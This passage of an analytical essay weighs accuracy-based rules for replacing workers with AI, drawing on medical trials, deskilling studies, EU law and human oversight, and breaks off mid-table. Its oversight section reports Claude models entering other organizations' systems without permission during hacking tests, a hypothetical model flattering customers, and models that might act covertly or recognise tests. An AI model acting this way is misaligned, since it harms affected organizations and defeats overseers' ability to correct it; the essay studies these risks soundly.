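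Two randomized trials show how much can depend on the interface. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. All of them could use conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chatbot. Blinded graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, giving points for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps.

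The second trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 physicians. The researchers gave them a customized version of GPT-4 and had them paste in the whole case, rather than leaving them to work out how to use the chatbot. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, and the AI then gave its own assessment and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed.

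| Who answered | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

In the first trial, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the physicians' scores, and the replacement rule would have raised the score by about 16 points. In the second, GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores by 7 to 10 points. Replacing them might have added a few more, but the difference between the teams and GPT-4 alone could have been due to chance. Because the trials had different physicians, graders and versions of the model, comparing them can only suggest that the interface was a large part of the problem in the first trial.

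The second trial, by Everett and colleagues, doesn't show that the physicians added anything to GPT-4. Both teams scored slightly below the AI, and the comparison used only 30 AI responses. A better interface may just have helped physicians accept more of the AI's answers.

When physicians pasted their answers into the new interface along with the case, the AI's "independent" assessment appeared to shift toward theirs, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze the case first. That could remove some of the disagreements that make a second opinion useful. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI assess the case before it receives the physician's answer. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but not on weighing the evidence.

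"GPT-4 alone" also had human help. In the first trial, the researchers developed its prompt over several attempts, and clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts of each case. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician, because the test left out skills such as interviewing patients and gathering data. A rule that replaced physicians because of the gap between 92% and 74% would also remove them from work that neither score measured.

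In a related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat and manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources. So although physicians didn't benefit from an ordinary chatbot in the diagnosis trial, that result doesn't apply to all of their work.

### Conversation instead of advice

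Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model, which let them do more than accept or reject its answer. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

People who worked with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, so these teams achieved complementarity even though the model was the stronger partner. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o added 24 points to people's accuracy and Llama 16. Each entry condition would have gone wrong with one of the models:

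| Model | Compared with people on average | Replacement rule | L2CU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More accurate | Sets people aside and loses the team's gain over the model | Admits people |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Less accurate | Keeps people | Rejects people, who presumably lose the 16 points |

As with the meta-analysis, the last column can't show how well an L2CU joint model would have done.

Some of the gain seems to have come from the conversation. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone, teams were right 4.6 points more often than if they had deferred to whichever partner was more accurate on that question. A joint correctness table would count these questions as failures for both partners and wouldn't show that the team could get them right.

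Riedl and Weidmann then applied a similar analysis to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. These teams did better on average than people or the AI alone. But nearly all their gains came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right, and they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. On the logical reasoning task, the teams' advantage over the AI disappeared once the analysis accounted for which questions were chosen.

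In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people's unaided ability correlated only weakly (0.34) with how well they worked with a model, though the correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of the usual three. People who tailored their prompts to what the model knew, or seemed not to know, did better with the model but not clearly better alone. The researchers inferred this habit from the prompts people happened to write, so they can't be sure it caused the better results.

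The result may not last as models improve. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 29% of these questions wrong, and a current model would leave far fewer errors for people to correct. The questions were also multiple choice. Most people answered only three without the model, which is enough to estimate patterns across the group but far too few to decide whether to admit any one person.

### Finding out whether the person has anything to add

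To find out why a team is no more accurate than its model, a developer can record the person's answers before they see the model's and have a program combine the two. If the best combination is no better than the model on new cases, the person probably has nothing to add to the model's answers. If the combination beats the model but the person's own final decisions don't, the problem is how the person uses the advice or how the interface presents it. Randomly assigning people to different interfaces, or to training and feedback, can help show which.

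If people have useful information but overrule the model at the wrong times, an employer can keep collecting their first answers and let the program make the final choice, instead of excluding them. L2CU's joint model works this way. This approach takes as much of people's time as before, so the improvement has to be worth their wages.

There is some evidence from medicine that adding people to AI models can make diagnoses more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of errors. The most accurate groups had several people and several models, though, so the result doesn't show that one weaker doctor would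 improve one strong model.

A program can also combine answers badly. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes an AI that looks for a missing corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. A fixed formula averaged the AI's probability with the doctor's confidence, weighting them equally for senior doctors and giving the AI 70% of the weight for junior ones. Senior doctors were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% when combined with the AI. The AI alone averaged 97%, but that average covers several datasets, so it isn't clear that the combination beat it. It would also have been better to base the weights on the doctors' measured accuracy, and on how often they and the AI were right on the same cases, than on seniority.

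When people keep misusing AI advice and a program can't combine their answers with the AI's well, the best option may be to divide the cases between people and the AI. In a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarize, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, an error called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues favor assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI over having radiologists read with the AI's help.

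That recommendation is closer to learning to defer than to the replacement rule. Radiologists would not see the AI's advice, but they would still decide the cases that people read better than the AI does.

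## What rejection does to the people who are rejected

Radiologists keep part of their work when cases are divided between them and an AI. Under the replacement and L2CU rules, a comparison of two scores decides what happens to someone's job. Anyone who scores below the model loses all of their work under the replacement rule. Under the L2CU rule, a strong expert keeps the work but can no longer use the joint model.

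### Who answers for the outcome

Under the replacement rule, the pathologist who scored 81 against the classifier's 89 would stop reading Spitz slides. If the classifier later missed a melanoma, the pathologist could not reasonably be held responsible for a diagnosis they had no part in. The hospital chose the classifier and the rule, so it should be held responsible, along with the developer if the software was faulty.

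An expert whom the L2CU rule rejects presumably still signs each diagnosis alone and is responsible for it. But if the expert makes a mistake that the joint model would have caught, the hospital shares the responsibility because it withheld the model.

People whom the L2CU rule admits are in a more awkward position, because the joint model can turn their correct label into a wrong one while their name stays on the record. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) notes that influence over a decision can be separated from accountability for it, and that people tend to keep their titles and sign-offs after a system has begun to steer the decisions. A hospital could protect admitted users by storing their own label next to the final one.

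### Skill after exposure to AI

Someone set aside by the replacement rule also stops practicing. The closest medical evidence concerns doctors who used an AI for only part of their work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

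The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth or cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was not randomized, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening program, which let the centers take more patients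 from the waiting list.

Other figures in the study are also reasons for caution. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI on, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The drop in detection without the AI was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the fourteen male doctors, so a few people may account for much of it.

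Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in a letter that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

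A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Endoscopists | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
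|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain while using the AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. But three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

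Neither study covers people who stop doing the task, as the replacement rule requires, and they could lose more skill. The L2CU rule should do less damage, because both the people it admits and the experts it rejects keep labeling cases unaided. The people it admits might still take less care if they expect the model to catch their mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support.

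### Novices who never get to practice

Novices score below the model because they have had too little practice, and the replacement rule then denies them that practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in precision medicine, describes the concern that trainees lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation when machines take over tasks. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises the possibility that early-career physicians never acquire some skills.

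A low score early in training can be a poor guide to later ability. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees got better at detecting adenomas after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies and then outperformed consultants. A hospital that tested them after 50 and excluded everyone who scored below an AI could have lost some of its best future doctors. The pass mark also rises as the model improves, so a trainee who gains two points a year never catches up with a model that gains three.

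The L2CU rule admits novices because they score below the model, but L2CU never shows them the final label, so they repeat the task without having their mistakes corrected. A developer could easily show novices the joint model's answer, but should do so only after they have committed to their own.

Two experiments suggest why the order matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people worked on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. They asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and those who put in more independent effort improved more. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved fraction problems with AI help later solved fewer alone than a control group did, and skipped more. That comparison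 may exaggerate the harm, because participants had to solve at least 3 of the 12 practice problems to stay in the analysis, and weaker participants could meet that requirement with the AI's help.

A hospital that applies the replacement rule could still train novices on archived slides with known answers, at no risk to patients. This wouldn't work for colonoscopy, which takes skill with the instrument as well as a trained eye.

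### When the AI hands out the work

Excluding weaker people is often unnecessary if the AI can pass them suitable cases. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared four ways of labeling 100 images, each with ten possible answers:

| Who labeled the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
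| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, which could pass images to a person | 87.0% |

The AI handed the person any image for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average person's accuracy. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. More than half of the people who worked alone scored below the AI, so the replacement rule would exclude most such people and lower accuracy by about ten points.

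People who decided which images to delegate to the AI gained little, because they misjudged which ones they would get wrong. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues suggested a good strategy, and people followed it diligently but did no better than the AI alone. Letting workers choose their own cases when they want to may therefore lower accuracy.

The AI's delegation in that study was simulated. Participants labeled all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which ones the AI would have delegated to them. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested how people react when an AI actually delegates images to them. They gave 196 people 20 images each. One group knew that an AI had picked their images, another got AI-picked images without knowing it, and a third got random ones.

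| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the AI had picked the images | 84.5% | 3.65 |
| Didn't know | 83.7% | 3.62 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 |

The AI would have been right on only 60% of the images it delegated to people. Together, the AI and the people who knew about the delegation reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to people's greater confidence in their own ability, since the images suited them.

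However, nobody in this experiment lost work, because everyone labeled 20 images for $1.50. The reported accuracies imply that the AI passed only about 17% of images to people. In a real labeling job, someone paid by the image would lose the other five-sixths of the work and might be much less satisfied.

Other people also seem to care about more than accuracy when they assign work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites healthcare surveys in which people accepted AI more readily when it assisted professionals than when it replaced them. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski et al., 2026), 800 people played a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the project.

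People treated one point of accuracy as worth about 3 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low and about 6 when they were high. For an eight-point accuracy gap like the one in the Spitz study, the human would need roughly 24 points of enjoyment to keep a low-stakes project and 49 to keep a high-stakes one. So people came closer to the replacement rule as the stakes rose, but they didn't fully adopt it.

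Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. At high stakes, 11 of them weighted accuracy so heavily that enjoyment could rarely change the outcome. An employer who lets a language model assign important work may end up applying something like the replacement rule without having chosen it.

### Whether the test is fair

In a short test, a few badly chosen items can put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose that two of 200 images show objects that one group of workers has rarely seen. Everyone in that group misses both, and everyone else gets them right. The group's average score is then 94% instead of 95%. If individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the two rules have these effects:

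| Model's accuracy | Replacement rule keeps: other workers | Replacement rule keeps: affected group | L2CU rule admits: other workers | L2CU rule admits: affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 79% | 66% | 21% | 34% |
| 95% | 50% | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| 97% | 21% | 12% | 79% | 88% |

US guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Under the replacement rule, the affected group is kept at 83% of the other workers' rate with the 93% model, but at only 54% with the 97% model. The workers and the test are the same, so upgrading the model can by itself create a legal problem. The L2CU rule has the opposite bias, because the two images make the affected group more likely to get the tool.

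Once workers in the US show that a test has such an effect on a protected group, the employer must prove that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose by refusing an equally good alternative that excludes fewer people. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but workers can still sue. The law generally doesn't protect independent contractors, who include most crowd workers. EU law similarly forbids a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

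The replacement rule seems unnecessary where a joint system performs better, as L2CU's did on CIFAR-10H. An employer could still argue that a human label for every image costs too much.

A test may also reject people for errors that have little to do with the job. A worker who confuses trucks with automobiles can fail a ten-class test even if the employer only needs to separate vehicles from animals. Before rejecting anyone, an employer should check how many of their errors would have changed the outcome of the work.

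### European rules on software that allocates work

The EU's AI Act lists employment among its high-risk areas, including AI systems that allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits and those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A router probably qualifies if it learns from a doctor's past errors which cases to send them. Software that only compares two scores may not, because the Act's definition of an AI system is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. L2CU is more likely to qualify than a score comparison because it uses a trained algorithm to sort users by their mistakes.

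The EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. Its high-risk rules for employment were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date is in force.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital labor platforms, including online labeling, and its rules on automated decisions protect the self-employed as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. A platform that automatically locked out every labeler who scored lower than a model would violate these rules.

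EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and workers' rights under it depend largely on whether their country has done so. The directive doesn't apply to a hospital that tests its own staff.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to hospitals. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where an exception allows such a decision, for example when a contract requires it, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Rejection would probably be serious enough if it took away a person's main source of income, but might not be if it took away only one type of slide.

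Having a manager approve the result may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

### What patients and workers may prefer

Patients, however, have a strong claim to the more accurate diagnosis. On the Spitz figures, relying on the pathologist who scored 81 instead of the classifier would mean eight more errors per 100 patients. Those patients never agreed to accept more errors to keep the pathologist in practice. According to Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, one side of the colonoscopy debate asks who cares about lost skill if doctors find more cancer. The other side answers that a biased, unsupervised AI could repeat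 its mistakes on a massive scale.

The patients have a claim to the most accurate decision available, which isn't always the model's. In both delegation experiments, an AI that sent some cases to people would have been best for patients in a comparable situation.

Some workers may also prefer to leave. Collins and colleagues warn that AI could take over tasks people enjoy and leave them with less pleasant ones, such as checking its output. A pathologist who had to sign hundreds of the classifier's reports a day, with no time to look at the slides, would still be liable for the diagnoses but would no longer make them. Jadad warns against both excluding people unnecessarily and keeping them in a role that has become ceremonial. Moving the pathologist to slides that the classifier can't read might be better for everyone.

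### Notice, retesting, appeal and advice

The easiest remedy is for an employer to tell people in advance what the test measures, what the model scored and what will happen to those it rejects. This gives them time to prepare or to report a problem, such as a screen that doesn't let them zoom in. Under the L2CU rule, it also gives experts who want the tool a reason to answer a few questions wrong on purpose, since they can get it that way.

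Retesting helps people who were unlucky or have improved, but it can also let someone pass by luck. The CIFAR-10H user whose true accuracy is three points below the model's has about an 8% chance of matching or beating it on 200 images. With five separate attempts, the chance of doing so at least once is 34%. If the employer pools all 1,000 answers instead, the chance falls below 0.1%. Pooling is unfair to someone who has trained since the first test, so the employer should start a new record for that person.

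The retest should use new items, answered without AI help. Wu and colleagues found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people scored higher with AI help than they later did alone. For the same reason, van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

An appeal can correct mistakes that a retest would repeat, such as a wrong answer key. It only needs to cover the items that either the person or the model got right, but not both. For the Spitz pathologist, that means 18 slides, and the classifier was right on 13 of them. If the key turned out to be wrong on four of those 13, the scores would be tied and, under the replacement rule, the pathologist would stay. The reviewer could also check whether the errors were serious and whether the test conditions caused them.

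Advising the people whom the L2CU rule rejects works better than excluding them, because the joint model can flag a disagreement without changing a near-perfect expert's label.

For people the replacement rule rejects, the equivalent remedy is to let them keep the task and give them the model's advice. They usually end up less accurate than the model alone, so this remedy would be worse for patients. Concern for their reputation can make the problem worse. Almog let workers choose which trait their public feedback would highlight. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. A better compromise is to have the AI send rejected workers the cases they are likely to get right, with a guaranteed minimum number so that they keep their skill and some of their income.

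## Human oversight of a model that scores higher than its overseers

Sending people suitable cases lets them keep some of their work, but it doesn't settle who may overrule the model or switch it off. The replacement rule decides only who supplies answers. Someone who accepts it might go further and argue:

1. The model is more accurate than the person.
2. When the two disagree, the model is therefore more likely to be right.
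3. The person's interventions will therefore do more harm than good.
4. So the person should lose the power to intervene.

The L2CU rule leads to a similar result without this argument, since the people it admits can't overrule the joint model.

### What the accuracy test leaves out

The first step is true of the test items, but the work may change in ways the test didn't cover. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A score on hacking exercises doesn't measure whether a model will stop when the target turns out to be real. A person with much less hacking skill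 could have ended the test after noticing one real web address.

An accuracy score also doesn't measure whether the work serves a good purpose. If an insurer began using the Spitz classifier's labels to refuse treatment, the labels could remain just as accurate, and only someone who knew about the refusals could object. A high score can even hide a wrong goal. For example, a model trained to write replies that customers rate highly might outscore every employee by flattering the customers.

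The second step holds for disagreements as a whole, at least when there are two equally common answers. But people don't have to intervene every time they disagree with the model. A pathologist who is right in only 5 of 18 disagreements may still be right in most of those where the model's answer looks absurd.

The third step fails when some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose a hospital uses a model to set the doses for 10,000 prescriptions a year. On a test, the model chooses the right dose 97% of the time and a pharmacist 90%. Of the model's 300 errors a year, 290 are slightly wrong doses that each do 1 unit of harm, and 10 are tenfold overdoses that each do 1,000 units. The pharmacist reviews every dose and corrects 8 of the 10 overdoses, which are easy to spot, but misses the slightly wrong doses and changes 200 correct doses to slightly wrong ones.

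| | Model alone | Model with the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong doses | 290 | 490 |
| Dangerous overdoses | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Total harm | 10,290 | 2,490 |

The pharmacist lowers accuracy but prevents 76% of the harm. Even a pharmacist who caught only one overdose in ten would prevent 1,000 units of harm while adding 200. Neither entry condition would capture this benefit, but boundary regret would, because it accounts for the harm that errors cause.

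A short test would probably not reveal the problem either. The model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 prescriptions, so there is an 82% chance that a test of 200 would include none.

### The case against human overseers

The example assumes that the pharmacist notices the overdoses, and the accuracy test didn't measure that. Experiments suggest that people often miss a model's mistakes, especially after seeing its answer.

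*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested 416 online raters on 3,957 items, many of them tasks an overseer might face, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet.

Without help, the committees were right on more than a third of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Their errors also overlapped less with the models' errors than Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's errors overlapped with each other, so a second model would have been a weaker check than a committee.

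Help from AI reduced this advantage. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The published accuracies are enough to work out how often only one side was right:

| Human committee | Compared with | Only the committee right | Only the model right |
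|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% |
| Three suggested answers | Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| No help | Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Task split into parts | Gemini | 8.0% | 6.9% |

With either kind of help, the committees' overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, but they caught roughly 40% fewer of the model's errors. They also recognized fewer of the unsafe plans: 81% and 85%, compared with 90% without help. The comparisons were not randomized, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference.

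Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But the gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting the task into parts didn't help people detect deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because the parts dealt with the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

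People can do badly even when they know that a model makes mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with two possible answers, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, an older model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. After the discussion, people were right 71% of the time, below the model's 75%. On the 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong, they were right only 72 times, compared with about 96 expected from guessing.

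People did real checking in 40 of those 72 successes, either by drawing out contradictions or by piecing the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

People also overrule models that are right. If the unaided committees had always had the final say over Sonnet, they would have changed 12.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.5% from right to wrong. This fits the Vaccaro meta-analysis, in which teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human. People are also too slow for some tasks. Jadad gives the examples of high-frequency trading and defense against cyberattacks, where waiting for a human decision would make the outcome worse.

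A further objection is that weak oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Margondai and colleagues report that Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's warning that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They coined the title, by analogy with greenwashing, for the practice of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does.

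Wilson and colleagues point out that there can be a legal incentive to add a person, because doing so may take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid those rules when the person relies heavily on the system's output.

The same objection applies to the pharmacist. A hospital that trusts the pharmacist to catch overdoses may never install an automatic dose limit, which could catch most overdoses more reliably. If the pharmacist then misses one, the hospital can blame the pharmacist. An automatic limit is probably better for errors that the hospital can describe in advance. The pharmacist is more useful for errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but those are also the hardest to test for.

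### Reasons for authority that don't depend on accuracy

These findings give good reason to doubt that any particular person is an effective overseer. But they don't establish the fourth step of the argument, because people may need the power to intervene for reasons other than being more accurate than the model.

One reason for human oversight is accountability. Whoever answers for an outcome needs enough information, time and power to affect it. If a hospital holds a pharmacist responsible for a dose, the pharmacist needs to be able to change it. If the hospital takes that power away, it should accept the responsibility itself, and then its managers need to be able to stop the model. Accountability doesn't require that everyone who scores below the model be able to overrule it.

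Another reason for human oversight is uncertainty about what the model is trying to do. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they want Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They worry that, because training is imperfect, a model could have harmful values without its developers, or even the model itself, knowing, but they don't claim that people reason better than Claude.

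They argue that if a model has good values, letting people stop it costs little, whereas if it has bad values, the same power could prevent a disaster. A simple inequality makes the trade-off explicit. The power to stop the model is worth keeping if

p × s × D > (1 − p) × c

The power to shut down a model is worth keeping if p × s × D is greater than c, where p is the chance that the model has harmful values, s is the chance that people would stop it in time, D is the harm they would prevent, and c is the expected harm from stopping a good model unnecessarily. Suppose p is 1%, s is 10%, and the disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as one unnecessary shutdown. Then p × s × D equals the harm from 10 unnecessary shutdowns, so the power is worth keeping unless people would shut down a good model more than about ten times.

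The overseer's accuracy matters only indirectly. An inaccurate overseer may stop a good model more often, which raises c, or fail to notice a bad one, which lowers s. If s is close to zero, as the experiments suggest it might be for some overseers, the power to stop the model is worth little. The argument also holds only if the model complies when someone tries to stop it, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

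The constitution limits who may oversee Claude. When people with a legitimate role disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, so oversight depends heavily on the company. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that always submitted to control would be only as safe as the people in charge of it. They also describe the current limits on Claude's autonomy as temporary and expect to loosen them as ways of checking its values improve.

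The weight of this argument depends on how confidently anyone can rule out harmful values in a model. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that would affect their behavior across many situations. But it acknowledges that the models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognize tests more often, than it believes.

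Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

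Anthropic's case for trusting its models rests partly on the claim that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. As models improve, that claim will probably become harder to defend, and the models will also become more accurate than a growing number of their overseers. The accuracy argument for removing people's authority would therefore seem most convincing just as this reason for trusting the models was disappearing.

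Uncertainty about aims matters much less for a narrow system such as the Spitz classifier, which only labels slides and can't plan or act. The main reasons for human authority over it are accountability and the chance that the slides, patients or uses will change.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) adds two arguments for keeping people involved in overseeing advanced AI. The first is that people's values change, and an AI can't be sure what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. The second is that, although people can scheme and sabotage, institutions have long experience of guarding against untrustworthy people and very little of guarding against untrustworthy AI.

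### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices as well as the employment software discussed earlier. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it isn't working properly
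- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Under Article 26, the organization using the system must give this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rules for AI in medical devices were due to start on August 2, 2027, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal would postpone them to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

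Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to be more accurate than the system. A hospital could therefore use the replacement rule to decide who labels slides and still comply, as long as someone competent could understand, override and stop the classifier. It probably couldn't comply if it used the rule to remove everyone with those powers. Admitting people under the L2CU rule isn't enough to satisfy Article 14, because they never see the joint model's final label and can't reverse it. The hospital would need to give someone the power to do both separately. An expert whom the L2CU rule rejects presumably works without the AI, so there is no AI output to oversee.

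Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, an organization can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There is no exception for systems that are more accurate than the people checking them.

Margondai and colleagues note that legal scholars have applied Green's criticism to Article 14. If people can't reliably detect a system's errors, appointing an overseer doesn't satisfy a requirement for effective oversight. Margondai and colleagues recommend that regulators set measurable standards, such as the share of errors an overseer must detect, rather than only requiring a person to be present.

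### Using accuracy to assign labeling but not authority

The hospital in the prescription example can let the model set doses and still keep people able to intervene. The table compares several ways to organize the review. It assumes that the pharmacist corrects 80% of the overdoses they review and introduces errors into about 2% of other doses, or 0.2% if the hospital allows changes only for clear errors. It also assumes that the 1,000 prescriptions for the riskiest drugs include 8 of the 10 overdoses.

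| Doses the pharmacist reviews | Doses reviewed | Overdoses corrected, on average | Total harm |
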